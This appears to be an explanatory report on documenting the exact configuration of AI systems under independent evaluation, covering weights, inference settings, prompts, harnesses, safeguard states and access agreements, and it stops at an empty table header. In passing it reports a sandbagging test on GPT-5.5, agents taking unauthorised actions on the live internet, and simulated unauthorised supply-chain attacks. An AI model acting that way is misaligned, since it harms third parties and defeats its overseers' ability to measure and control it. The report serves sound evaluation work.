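# Giving independent AI evaluators a consistent, versioned description of the system under test

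## What is being tested when an AI system is evaluated

An AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. Evaluators may ask a language model a thousand chemistry questions, give it a practice computer network to break into, or spend weeks trying to get past its refusals. The companies that build the most capable systems run such tests themselves. Some also let outsiders run them, because governments, customers and insurers want figures that do not come from the seller.

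Evaluation results usually circulate under a product name, which doesn't identify exactly what the evaluators tested. A chatbot consists of trained weights and a good deal of surrounding software, and the developer can change the software, and sometimes the weights, without renaming the product. A result therefore holds for one configuration, an exact combination of components and settings. The system under test, a term AI evaluators have borrowed from computer systems testing, is everything that produced the tested behaviour.

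Regulators have not clearly distinguished AI models from AI systems. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary ambiguous in many of them. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, and that a system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The distinction has already mattered in a Chinese court, which convicted the developers of the app AlienChat of producing obscene material. Sun and colleagues report that the court blamed the system's developer, whose added components had drawn out the behaviour, rather than the underlying model.

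### The layers of a deployed system

The weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are the lowest layer of the system. Developers save them at intervals, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. A laboratory might give outside testers the checkpoint from the first week of a month and release the one from the third. A snapshot is a fixed, released version that customers can call by its own identifier, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page lists next to plain gpt-5.5. The plain name is an alias, which the provider can point to a different snapshot later. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces one alias, deepseek-chat, through ten documented releases in nineteen months, so tests run under that name at the start and end of the period were tests of different models.

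The form of a model's name does not show whether it refers to fixed weights. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot whose weights never change. Even with fixed weights, the computation can differ, because a host can store the weights at lower precision to save memory (quantization). Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision it used for each model.

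The system under test also includes its inference settings, which apply each time the model runs. They control how much randomness goes into the choice of words, how long an answer may be, and how much reasoning the model does first. OpenAI's *Models* page offers gpt-6-astra at five levels of reasoning effort, so that one identifier covers at least five configurations. A provider can also change what a setting does. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 10 January 2026 the company shortened the reasoning time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT at two settings, Standard and Light, and mistakenly shortened it at a third, Extended. It restored Extended on 4 February. An evaluator who chose Extended during those 25 days got less reasoning than the same setting had given before.

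The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's input. On 22 January 2026, during the same episode, OpenAI updated the personality prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational and better at adapting its tone. Such an edit needs no retraining and takes effect as soon as the developer deploys it. It is most likely to change the results of tests for flattery, tone or willingness to refuse.

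Tools let a model search the web, run code or edit files, and retrieval fetches documents and adds them to the model's input. Changing the document collection changes the answers even though the weights stay the same. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it also withdrew canvas, a writing and coding workspace, from that model and from GPT-5.5 Thinking. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute before it was renamed in February 2025, lists newly linked tools, longer context windows and access to fine-tuning among the changes after release that may call for a new test.

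Evaluators who test a model on long tasks add their own software, called a harness. A small harness might give the model a command line, return the output of each command, and let the model try again after an error. The choice of harness can change a score considerably. The developer also cannot fully describe the system under test without the evaluator, because the harness is part of that system and belongs to the evaluator.

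Routing decides which model, or whose servers, will handle a request. Until October 2025, ChatGPT sent conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. OpenAI then began sending them to GPT-5 Instant for users who had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model. A researcher studying how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis could have received answers from a different model without changing any visible setting.

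The hosting company also matters. In *IB2*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) ran 128 simulated office tasks on the same weights at the same nominal precision through two hosts. The model scored 26.12 through DeepInfra and 62.25 through CoreWeave. They later found limits that could not be inferred from the model's name. DeepInfra rejected requests with more than four images, while the test's request format called for thirteen. CoreWeave cut answers off at 32,768 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) despite advertising a maximum of 262,144. The researchers work for Iterate.ai, a company that keeps its test questions private, and they ran each configuration once, so the size of the gap deserves little weight. The image limit is easier to interpret because it belongs to the host and would have restricted any model served there.

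Classifiers are separate programs, often smaller models, that screen what goes into the main model and what comes out, and block what they classify as harmful. They are one kind of safeguard, along with refusal training, monitoring and account controls. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own interface lacks, so the same GPT-5 model behaves differently in the two places, as Abraham and Bucknall point out. Anthropic states that safety classifiers, the request router and sampling logic can all change while the model identifier stays the same, occasionally with "minor differences in observable behavior". That is probably a fair description for most customers. But an evaluator measuring whether the classifiers work is testing the classifiers themselves, so unchanged weights do little to show that the system under test is the same.

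"Safeguards off" is an ambiguous phrase. When a developer switches off the classifiers for a test, the model may still decline requests because its refusal training is in the weights.

Account controls and usage limits can affect which model a user gets. When GPT-6 Astra launched, business workspaces had no access until an administrator enabled it, 9to5Mac reported. From March 2026, paid ChatGPT users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking fell back to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, according to OpenAI. A long test run through such an account could start on one model and finish on another.

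The outermost layer is the surface, meaning the chat window, coding product or programming interface (API) through which requests arrive. The same model name can refer to different versions on different surfaces at the same time. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI had updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations but not in ChatGPT Work or in its coding agent, Codex.

Some researchers would add the people using the system to the list. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) counts workflows among the things an evaluation should specify and cites two medical trials. In a 2024 randomized trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points above colleagues using conventional resources, which was not a statistically significant difference, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above those colleagues. A follow-up used the same cases and scoring rubric, but the clinician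 and the AI assessed each case independently before the AI wrote a synthesis. Clinicians then reached 82–85% accuracy, compared with 75% with conventional resources. Readers cannot understand these results without a description of the workflow, whether it is considered part of the system or part of the test conditions.

Most of the changes above are known because the companies announced them, but an announcement may leave out details an evaluator needs. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it said the responses were easier to read and better paced, but did not state whether it had altered the weights, the system prompt or something else. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" only for a change that materially affects behaviour and that the provider does not publicly disclose. They found that published evaluations rarely identify the served version they describe, which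 makes both announced and silent changes harder to trace.

### Evaluations, audits and the people who do them

An evaluation produces a measurement, while an audit judges whether a claim is true or whether an organisation has met a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or the organisations running them, and verification as confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used for training. An audit can draw on both, as well as on company records and staff interviews. For example, counting how many of 500 attacks get past a classifier is an evaluation, whereas an audit would decide whether the company was truthful in claiming that its classifiers stop such attacks, or whether it kept to its own safety policy.

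Terminology varies somewhat. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls the broader judgement an assessment and a particular test within it an evaluation, while Brundage and colleagues use assessment as the general term for evaluation, verification or both. Whichever terms are used, measuring differs from judging. The difference matters for system descriptions because a sound measurement can support an unsound judgement. If the evaluators tested one configuration and the company's claim concerns another, an auditor who applies the results to the claim will be wrong even if the results are accurate.

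Most of what outsiders publish about frontier AI systems is evaluation. Brundage and colleagues concluded that frontier AI auditing, in their full sense of the term, did not yet exist as of December 2025, though they counted one review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. The AI Security Institute had earlier declined to treat its own tests as certificates of safety because it considered the science too young.

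Governments run some evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which began building its testing team in November 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have both tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then addressed. The private organisations include METR, which wrote the review of Anthropic's report and is best known for estimating the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Apollo Research studies deceptive behaviour. According to OpenAI, Apollo gave GPT-5.5 information suggesting that high scores might block its deployment, to see whether the model would underperform on purpose, and the model still answered correctly. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, develops tools for examining how models behave.

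These bodies test for different purposes, so they have good reasons to test different configurations. OpenAI sorts the claims behind most evaluations into three kinds: that a system has some capability, that its safeguards withstand attack, or that one system outperforms another under equal conditions. An evaluator measuring capability wants to keep refusals and filters from interfering. One testing safeguards needs them running as they will for customers, and one comparing systems needs to test them all under the same conditions.

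Few outside evaluators can freely choose the configuration they test, or even see it. According to Brundage and colleagues, most had only the access of an ordinary user at the end of 2025, while a select few had early or privileged access. Stenstrom and colleagues add that with closed-weight models, whose developers do not release the weights, no evaluator controls all three of the serving route, the numerical precision and the request limits. Somebody else has to describe whatever the evaluator cannot set or inspect.

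### Two results for one model

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model called Q. On Monday a government institute tests Q under an agreement with the developer, who has switched off the classifiers for the test. The institute gives Q 100 tasks that involve finding and exploiting security flaws, and Q completes 60. On Wednesday the developer edits the system prompt to tell the model to decline such work unless the user shows authorisation. On Friday a non-profit runs the same 100 tasks through the public product, with the classifiers on and the new prompt in place, and Q completes 12.

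Both groups publish their results and call the system they tested "Q". One newspaper reports that the model is good at hacking and another that it is well defended, although neither evaluator has made an error.

The institute tested the weights, including their refusal training, with the old prompt and no classifiers. That is roughly the system an attacker who had already beaten the classifiers could have used on Monday. The non-profit tested the system a customer could get on Friday. These are different systems, and each figure is informative about the one it was measured on.

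Separately, the system changed on Wednesday. The new prompt might have lowered the institute's result of 60, so that result may no longer hold even for Q without classifiers. The institute would not know unless the developer told it or it ran the tasks again. The non-profit also cannot say what its own test would have shown on Tuesday.

Q's results in the two runs differ by 48 tasks, but both the prompt and the classifiers changed between runs, so the published figures don't show how much of the gap is due to the classifiers. A third run, with the new prompt and the classifiers off, would help. If Q completed 55 tasks in that run, the prompt would account for 5 of the 48 and the classifiers, working alongside the new prompt, for the other 43. A fourth run, with the old prompt and the classifiers on, would show whether the classifiers have as large an effect without the new prompt. These comparisons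 assume that both groups used the same harness, gave Q the same number of attempts and scored it in the same way. Any difference in these could also contribute to the gap.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A complete description of Monday's system would not have revealed Wednesday's edit, and a dated notice of that edit would not make two tests comparable if they used different harnesses.

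## What a system description has to contain

A system description is the written, versioned specification that evaluators work from when they test a system. If each test of the imaginary model Q had come with one, readers of the two newspapers could have seen that the institute and the non-profit tested different systems.

System descriptions go back to the model card, which *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed as a short document published with a trained model. A model card gives the model's version and type, intended uses, evaluation results and known limitations. AI companies adopted the format widely, and many now publish much longer versions under names such as "system card". The original card described only the model, but evaluators now also need a description of the system built around it. tairc points out in *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation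 Reports* that one language model may be used in a document search tool, a customer-service assistant and a writing program, each with its own users and safeguards.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates a system's "identity conditions" from its "operational context". Identity covers the name, version, architecture, parameters and any fine-tuning. Context covers the means of access, settings, tools, budget and hardware. A description needs both, but few published results include them. EvalEval, a research coalition that collects evaluation results, reports that about 3% of the scores in its collection have complete documentation of the setup.

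### Identity and inference settings

The identity field should contain enough information to determine whether a given model is the one described. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft standard for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets this requirement. A product name is not enough, but a snapshot identifier with a release date usually is for a model on public sale. A checkpoint that evaluators see before release has no public identifier, so the developer has to supply an internal name, the date and time it saved the weights, and preferably a hash. A hash is a short string that a program computes from the files, and changing even one number in the weights produces a different string. The draft standard lists a cryptographic signature, which also shows who vouched for the files, as optional.

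Without this field, readers may attach a result to the wrong weights. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, that earlier snapshots can differ substantially from the released model and are often less capable. A reassuring result from an early checkpoint may therefore understate the released model's capabilities. Dates can also be ambiguous. The standard's sample wording dates the final version of an invented model 15/12/2024 and its release 1/20/2025, with the day first in one and the month first in the other, so the early version's date, 1/11/2024, could be in January or November. Writing dates in year-month-day order, as in 2024-11-01, avoids the problem.

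A system description also has to include inference settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together ten governments and their testing bodies, tells evaluators in *Best Practice* (July 2026) to document sampling settings such as temperature, which controls randomness. It adds that answers still vary at temperature zero, partly because of how a provider groups requests for processing, so recording the temperature doesn't make a run exactly repeatable. Evaluators should also report reasoning effort, the provider, and any known details of how the provider serves the model, including context length and numerical precision. Without this information, a reader comparing two scores can't tell whether the higher one came from a better model or more generous settings.

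Limits on output and running time can also greatly affect measured performance. OpenAI cites a UK AISI test on practice computer networks in which raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. Limits imposed by the developer belong in the system description because the evaluator could not exceed them, while any the evaluator chose belong in its own report.

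### Prompts, tools and harness

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators report the system prompt along with the model version, temperature and user prompts. When developers keep the system prompt confidential, the description can give evaluators the full text while the public version includes only a label and a date. Without the text or a dated label, evaluators won't notice when the prompt changes from one week to the next.

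A list of tools is incomplete without their permissions. "Command line" might mean one on a sealed practice machine or one on a machine connected to the open internet. In a recent incident report, AISI described running one cyber security challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. An agent that can reach the internet is a different system from one that can't, even if they have the same tools. Internet access can also inflate a score, because the agent may look up the answers.

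The harness field helps prevent mistaking weak software for a weak model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the harness used compaction, which condenses earlier material so the model keeps what it needs as the record grows. McCaslin and colleagues accept the name of an open-source harness as a sufficient description, but the entry should also include a version number because open-source software changes. The developer can describe the harness that customers use, and evaluators who bring their own can add an entry for it.

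### The state of each safeguard

Each safeguard needs its own entry listing its name, version, whether it is on, and its threshold if it has one. Suppose a classifier scores every request from 0 to 1 for how harmful it looks and blocks anything above 0.80. A request scoring 0.65 gets through. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.60, the classifier blocks the same request, though the entry "classifier: on" would be accurate in both cases. A new version of the classifier could also block the request with the threshold still at 0.80, by scoring it 0.85.

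McCaslin and colleagues ask reports to name the safeguards active in each evaluation and to state whether the evaluators tried to bypass them. Otherwise readers can mistake a model's refusals for a lack of knowledge, when an attacker who bypassed the safeguards could get the answers. Readers can't infer from a score whether safeguards were active, because removing them doesn't reliably raise scores. OpenAI's o1 model did better with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the extra training used to remove refusals may damage performance.

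A system description has to state which safeguards were running during the test. On 28 September 2026, the UK's AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or suppliers it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Readers can't apply that finding to the product without knowing which safeguards were running, because OpenAI strengthened Astra's protections after finding that the model met its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. AISI included this information in its report on the internet incident, which attributed 2 of the 19 unauthorised actions to GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled.

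A rate measured with the safety classifiers off describes the model's own tendencies rather than the product's behavior. A difference between two models' rates can be attributed to the models themselves only if their safeguards were in the same state during testing.

### Limits, intended use and differences from the deployed system

The developer should list known capabilities and limits partly so that evaluators can notice a broken setup. The International Network advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large gap, since a host may be serving the model in a degraded state. Without those scores, an evaluator might publish the effects of a server fault as a finding about the model. However, evaluators who know the expected score may stop looking for problems once they reach it.

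The description has to state the intended deployment, meaning who will use the system, through which product and for what. Without this, evaluators may spend their time on a version that few people will use. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that audit reports include the context of use and "obsolescence criteria", the conditions under which a finding should lapse. Its examples are substantial fine-tuning and changes to the system's components or deployment context. Nobody can tell whether the deployment context has changed without a record of the original.

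Known differences between the tested and deployed systems need their own field, even though a reader could find some of them by comparing other entries. McCaslin and colleagues require reports to state whether any tested version was identical to the deployed one. If none was, a report must estimate the difference in capability to earn full credit. They accept a brief qualitative estimate because there is no established method for estimating the difference. The developer can only predict the differences before release, so it has to revisit this field after launch.

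Current evaluation reports give little detail about the conditions of access. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each 0 to 2 points on every part of their template. The average for access and resources was 0.35, with 13 reports scoring 0 and none scoring 2. This category also includes the evaluators' time, computing power and funding, so the low average can't be attributed to missing safeguard information alone.

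### What existing documents ask for

The table compares five documents. The OpenAI entries come mainly from the company's May 2026 list of what a report should include about "the tested system". The International Network's guidance covers automated tests and leaves most questions about agents to other documents.

NIST AI 800-2 is a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened for comment in January 2026. Its column relies on others' accounts of the draft. The International Network refers readers to the draft for more detail on inference settings. Executive Gov, a trade news site, reports that the draft covers reasoning effort and internet access. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) lists agent scaffolding (another term for the harness), budgets and stopping conditions among the settings the draft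 covers. "Open" means these accounts don't settle the matter, and a dash means the document's reporting list doesn't name the field.

| Field | OpenAI | International Network | NIST AI 800-2 draft | STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues | Audit Cards, Staufer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Model | Model version and provider | Open | Exact version | Scope, such as model or scaffolding |
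| Inference settings | Reasoning setting; budget listed separately | Sampling, reasoning effort, known serving details | Inference settings, including reasoning effort | Sampling settings and resource ceilings, for full credit | — |
| System prompt | Prompts count as part of the harness | Prompt templates | Open | Prompting method; examples if possible, for full credit | — |
| Tools and permissions | Tool access | — | Internet access | Tools, and the environment for agents | — |
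| Harness | Harness | — | Scaffolding, budgets, stopping conditions | Scaffolding | Scope, as above |
| Safeguard state | Safeguards | On or off, with reasons | Open | Safeguards active in each test | Access with or without safeguards |
| Safeguard version and threshold | — | — | Open | — | — |
| Known capabilities and limits | — | — | Open | — | — |
| Intended deployment | — | — | Open | — | Context of use |
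| Differences from deployed system | How closely the test reflects the claim | — | Open | Whether identical; estimated gap for full credit | — |

Safeguard versions are among the gaps. OpenAI comes closest to asking for them, since it wants reports on safeguard tests to give "the safeguard configuration tested". That phrase could be read to include versions and thresholds, but a report that said only "production safeguards" could also comply. If the developer then replaced its classifier, a second report could use the same words to describe a different system.

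None of the four documents with complete columns calls for a hash of the weights or a list of known limits from the developer to set beside the test. Amironesei and Dunietz's draft covers more of these details. It has fields for limitations and intended use, and it requires a separate version identifier for the documentation. But it defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which leaves out guardrail classifiers. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that documentation of whole systems is "less mature", and that they found no principled basis for including some surrounding components and excluding others.

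A description written for an evaluation can use a more practical rule than a general standard can: it includes anything the developer could change that might alter the tested behaviour. The list will still be long, and Amironesei and Dunietz note that thorough documents are harder to keep current.

The other objection is that some details need to stay secret. A published threshold, for example, might help an attacker work out how far a request can go before the classifier blocks it. McCaslin and colleagues would let developers withhold sensitive details from the public if they give them to an independent third party, and ISED recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and developers. A label such as "classifier version 5" is of little use to an attacker, so the case for leaving it out of the public copy is weaker. Access agreements should set the terms on which evaluators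 see the rest.

### The precedent of SOC 2 reports

Auditors of cloud companies already work from a system description. Business customers often ask an online service for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the company's controls over security and sometimes over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets out what the report's system description must cover in its *2018 Description Criteria for a Description of a Service Organization's System in a SOC 2 Report*.

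The company's management writes the description. Among other things, it has to cover the services, the commitments made to customers, and the infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data that provide the services. It must also disclose certain security incidents, identify controls customers must operate themselves, and address outside suppliers whose controls the service depends on. The auditor then tests whether the description presents the system the company put into operation. Under the AICPA's criteria, a description fails if it leaves out or distorts information likely to affect its readers' decisions.

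A type 1 report applies to a single date. A type 2 report covers a period, often six or twelve months, and includes tests of whether the controls worked throughout. For a type 2 report, the AICPA also requires a description of significant changes to the system and its controls during the period. If a company replaced its login system in the fourth month, readers need to know that two login systems ran during the period.

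AI evaluators could borrow this division of work, with the developer writing the description and someone independent checking it. The treatment of customers and suppliers also fits quite well, since an evaluator may supply the harness and a separate company may host the model. However, the AICPA's criteria concern controls and offer no guidance on reasoning effort or classifier thresholds. A SOC 2 report appears after the period it covers has ended. That suits a customer who reviews a supplier once a year, but an evaluator midway through a three-week test needs to hear about a change immediately.

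### A description of an invented coding assistant

Pellwright is an invented coding assistant from an invented company, Osmere. Before outside testing begins, Osmere issues this description.

| Field | Pellwright system description, version 1.0.0 |
|---|---|
| Issued | 2026-09-01, 09:00 UTC, by Osmere's evaluation team |
| Identity | Snapshot pellwright-2026-08-24, from the checkpoint saved on 2026-08-20 at 14:10 UTC. Weights hash: 9f2c…e41b (full value in the evaluators' copy). Osmere hosts the model at 8-bit precision. Do not test through the alias pellwright-latest. |
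| Inference settings | Temperature 0.2. Reasoning effort: high (customers can choose low, medium or high; the default is high). Maximum 32,000 tokens per reply; context window 200,000 tokens. |
| System prompt | Prompt 14, dated 2026-08-25, 612 words. Full text in the evaluators' copy. |
| Tools and permissions | Reads and edits files in one project folder. Runs commands in an isolated container, with a limit of 10 minutes per command. Can download from one approved software library; no other internet access. Cannot publish code. |
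| Harness | Osmere Agent 3.2. Up to 150 steps and 2 million tokens per task; two retries after a failed command; compaction at 160,000 tokens. |
| Safeguards | Refusal training: in the weights, always active. Input classifier, version 5: on, blocks above 0.80. Output classifier, version 3: on, blocks above 0.70. Account monitor, version 2: off for test accounts. |
| Known capabilities and limits | Repaired 71 of 100 faults in Osmere's own test, with one attempt at each, in this configuration. Less reliable on projects above 500,000 lines. Osmere has tested only Python, JavaScript and Go. |
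| Intended deployment | Professional programmers, through an extension to their code editor. Not for unsupervised changes to live services. |
| Differences from the deployed system | Evaluators connect through the API, and customers through the editor extension. The account monitor is on for customers. Test accounts have higher usage limits. Osmere knows of no other differences on the date of issue. |

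An evaluator measuring Pellwright's capabilities without classifiers would be testing a different configuration, and Osmere would issue a separate description for it. The last row limits what anyone can conclude from the tests. An evaluator who sends 500 malicious requests from one account will learn how the classifiers respond, but not whether the account monitor would have suspended a customer after the tenth request.

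The three parts of the version number are called major, minor and patch. In software, where the convention comes from, a higher major number means that programs built for the old version may stop working. The International Network suggests the same pattern for evaluations, with the major number for significant design changes, the minor number for additions or adjustments, and the patch number for bug fixes. Its rule covers changes to the test rather than to the system under test, so Osmere has to adapt it.

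Osmere raises the patch number when it corrects the document without changing the system. If someone recounts the words in the system prompt and finds 621 rather than 612, the description becomes version 1.0.1. Osmere raises the minor number when the system changes but it expects earlier results to hold and has written down why. Extending the time limit for each command from 10 minutes to 12 would produce 1.1.0, with the patch number reset to zero. Each part is a whole number, so 1.10.0 follows 1.9.0.

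When the major number changes, earlier results don't carry over until someone repeats the relevant tests. Osmere's rule automatically requires a new major number for new weights, a new permission, or any change in a safeguard's state, version or threshold. Lowering the output classifier's threshold from 0.70 to 0.60 would therefore produce version 2.0.0, even if Osmere expected the effect to be small.

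Some corrections are too serious for a patch number. Osmere might discover that the input classifier had been off throughout testing, although version 1.0.0 listed it as on. The system would not have changed, but evaluators would have to reinterpret every result about its safeguards. Osmere should issue 2.0.0 in that case too, to warn people who relied on the old description.

The developer still has to judge whether a change is minor or major, and it has an interest in choosing minor because its good results then stand. It may also make an honest mistake. Two extra minutes per command make no difference to an evaluator asking short questions about code, but they could decide the outcome for one whose tasks each include an 11-minute build. An evaluator should treat a minor version number as Osmere's prediction that results will hold, and look at the field that changed before accepting it.

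## How evaluators obtain the description from the developer

Osmere could write Pellwright's description in an afternoon, because its engineers chose the settings. An outside evaluator gets the same information only if Osmere agrees to share it. Developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms. There is no standard procedure, but developers and evaluators describe similar steps in roughly the same order.

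### From scope to published report

The developer and evaluators first agree on what the test is for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the most capable models, described three purposes in August 2025. Outsiders can confirm the developer's own results, test the system by their own methods, or lend expertise that the developer lacks. The purpose determines how much of the description the evaluators need. To repeat one of the developer's tests, they need a near-identical version of the model and the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. If they use their own methods, a representative version of the model and the existing documents may be enough. Evaluators who try to break the safeguards need those safeguards in place and a list of known weaknesses, so that they don't spend time rediscovering them.

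The Forum also holds that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary. This is hard to apply to a system the evaluator hasn't seen. An evaluator who doesn't know that Pellwright has an account monitor won't ask which version is running, and a scope agreed in the first week may leave the monitor out. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute write and approve their experiments and draft the form of the report before they receive a model. This also gives them time to work out what to ask the developer.

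The scope also covers time. The Institute allows one to two weeks for a light, automated round of tests and several weeks for an intensive one, but evaluators don't always get that long. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It adds that extra documents are of little use to a team with no time to read them. During longer access, however, the developer may change the model substantially while the evaluators are still working.

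OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with assessors. Assessors must keep confidential the terms of the contract, the outputs of unreleased models and whatever they learn about OpenAI's technology. They may publish research only after OpenAI has reviewed and approved it in writing. An evaluator who receives a system description under these terms can't reprint it in a report without that approval.

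The definition of "non-public models" in the excerpts could cause particular trouble because it includes individual versions and snapshots that OpenAI hasn't released by the time the evaluator wants to publish. Read literally, it keeps results from an early checkpoint confidential unless OpenAI approves their release, even after a later checkpoint has gone on sale under the same product name.

Evaluators also need to protect their test questions, because a developer that keeps them can train its next model on them. The AI Security Institute therefore wants guarantees that developers won't log its tests, and OpenAI says it has offered some assessors "zero-data retention where needed". OpenAI also offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and it says payment never depends on the result.

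The developer then hands over documents and access to the model. The AI Security Institute asks for the version that will go on sale and a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the institute's own examples. OpenAI provides models intended for the public by default and gives deeper access when it thinks the test requires it.

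For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received API access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI also supplied updated answers to a risk questionnaire and a guide for outside assessors on setting up its Codex harness. Evaluators who follow the guide start from the same setup. But the materials METR lists don't include a single document that identifies the checkpoint, harness and safeguards under one version number, so evaluators in that position have to assemble the system description themselves.

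Evaluators can fill some of the gaps in the description by talking with the developer. The AI Security Institute asks for regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the people who know most about evaluating the model. It wants to hear about internal results, ways of drawing out capabilities, and current and planned safeguards. An evaluator could easily record a planned safeguard as one already in place. If an Osmere engineer mentions on a call that a new output classifier will be ready by launch, someone should write that down as a plan, with a date, and check later whether it happened.

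METR (2025) used all of these channels when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic supplied unredacted internal material, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. METR tried to mark where its conclusions rested on evidence that readers couldn't see.

Evaluators should test the description as well as the system. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that documents show how a developer intended a system to work, which may differ from how it runs. Repeating a developer's tests often reveals mistakes in the original setup or results that depend on small changes in wording. Evaluators can run simple checks of the same kind on the description. For example, if Pellwright's description lists 0.80 as the score above which the input classifier blocks requests, an evaluator with access to the scores can send requests that score above and below 0.80 and see which get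 through.

Sometimes the only check available is another statement from the developer. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once attested to METR that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The attestation was better than nothing, but METR could not see the results behind it.

Finally, the developer reviews the draft. OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual errors. This review is useful for the description because the developer is best placed to notice that an evaluator has recorded the wrong snapshot. However, a right of approval goes much further than a right to correct mistakes. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

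To keep their exchanges with developers open, evaluators could publish a record showing which of the developer's comments on a draft they adopted and why they rejected the others. OpenAI kept a similar record of outside reviewers' recommendations on its method for estimating the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, its open-weight model.

The developer may also want time to fix what the evaluators found before they publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI includes this among its seven principles for outside assessments. The request is reasonable when publication would reveal a working attack. But the system tested may no longer exist by the time people read the report, so the report has to identify the version from before the fix.

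### Access levels and assurance levels

Evaluators describe their access inconsistently, and Charnock and colleagues propose a common scale for tests of dangerous capabilities. They consider access to the model, information about it, and time. Black-box access lets evaluators send requests and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave each word, and permits fine-tuning. White-box access lets evaluators examine and alter the model's computation.

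At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators have black-box access to the system, including earlier checkpoints and a helpful-only version, and can switch the classifiers on and off. They receive the system prompt, the system's tools and permissions, and information about how its safeguards work and perform. They can observe the classifiers' effects themselves, but the developer provides only assertions about its internal tests. They therefore depend on the developer's word for nearly everything about those results, and they also depend on it for the training data.

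AL2 adds grey-box access, the inference settings and a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests. Evaluators can change the sampling settings and see how the classifiers respond to particular requests. They still have to trust the reported results of internal tests, because they see the methods but not the transcripts.

At AL3, evaluators get white-box access, classifier thresholds, the harness design, and full internal reports with transcripts. They can check the developer's claims against the underlying records, so they rely less on its word, but they still need some assurance that the records are complete. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators getting white-box access to a closed model, but they considered AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies in January 2026.

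In Pellwright's description, the system prompt belongs to AL1, the temperature to AL2, and the classifier thresholds to AL3. An evaluator restricted to AL1 would miss details needed to say what had been tested. The scale appears to reflect how sensitive each detail is more than how useful it is to an evaluator, and a temperature setting isn't especially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues allow companies to mix levels, so a developer could provide a complete description while giving only black-box access to the model.

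Unlike the ALs, Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) measure how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Deep access to one model for one week might meet much of AL3 but still support only a weak conclusion about the company. The costs below are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues, who call them very uncertain.

| Level | Typical work | What auditors take on trust | Estimated cost |
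|---|---|---|---|
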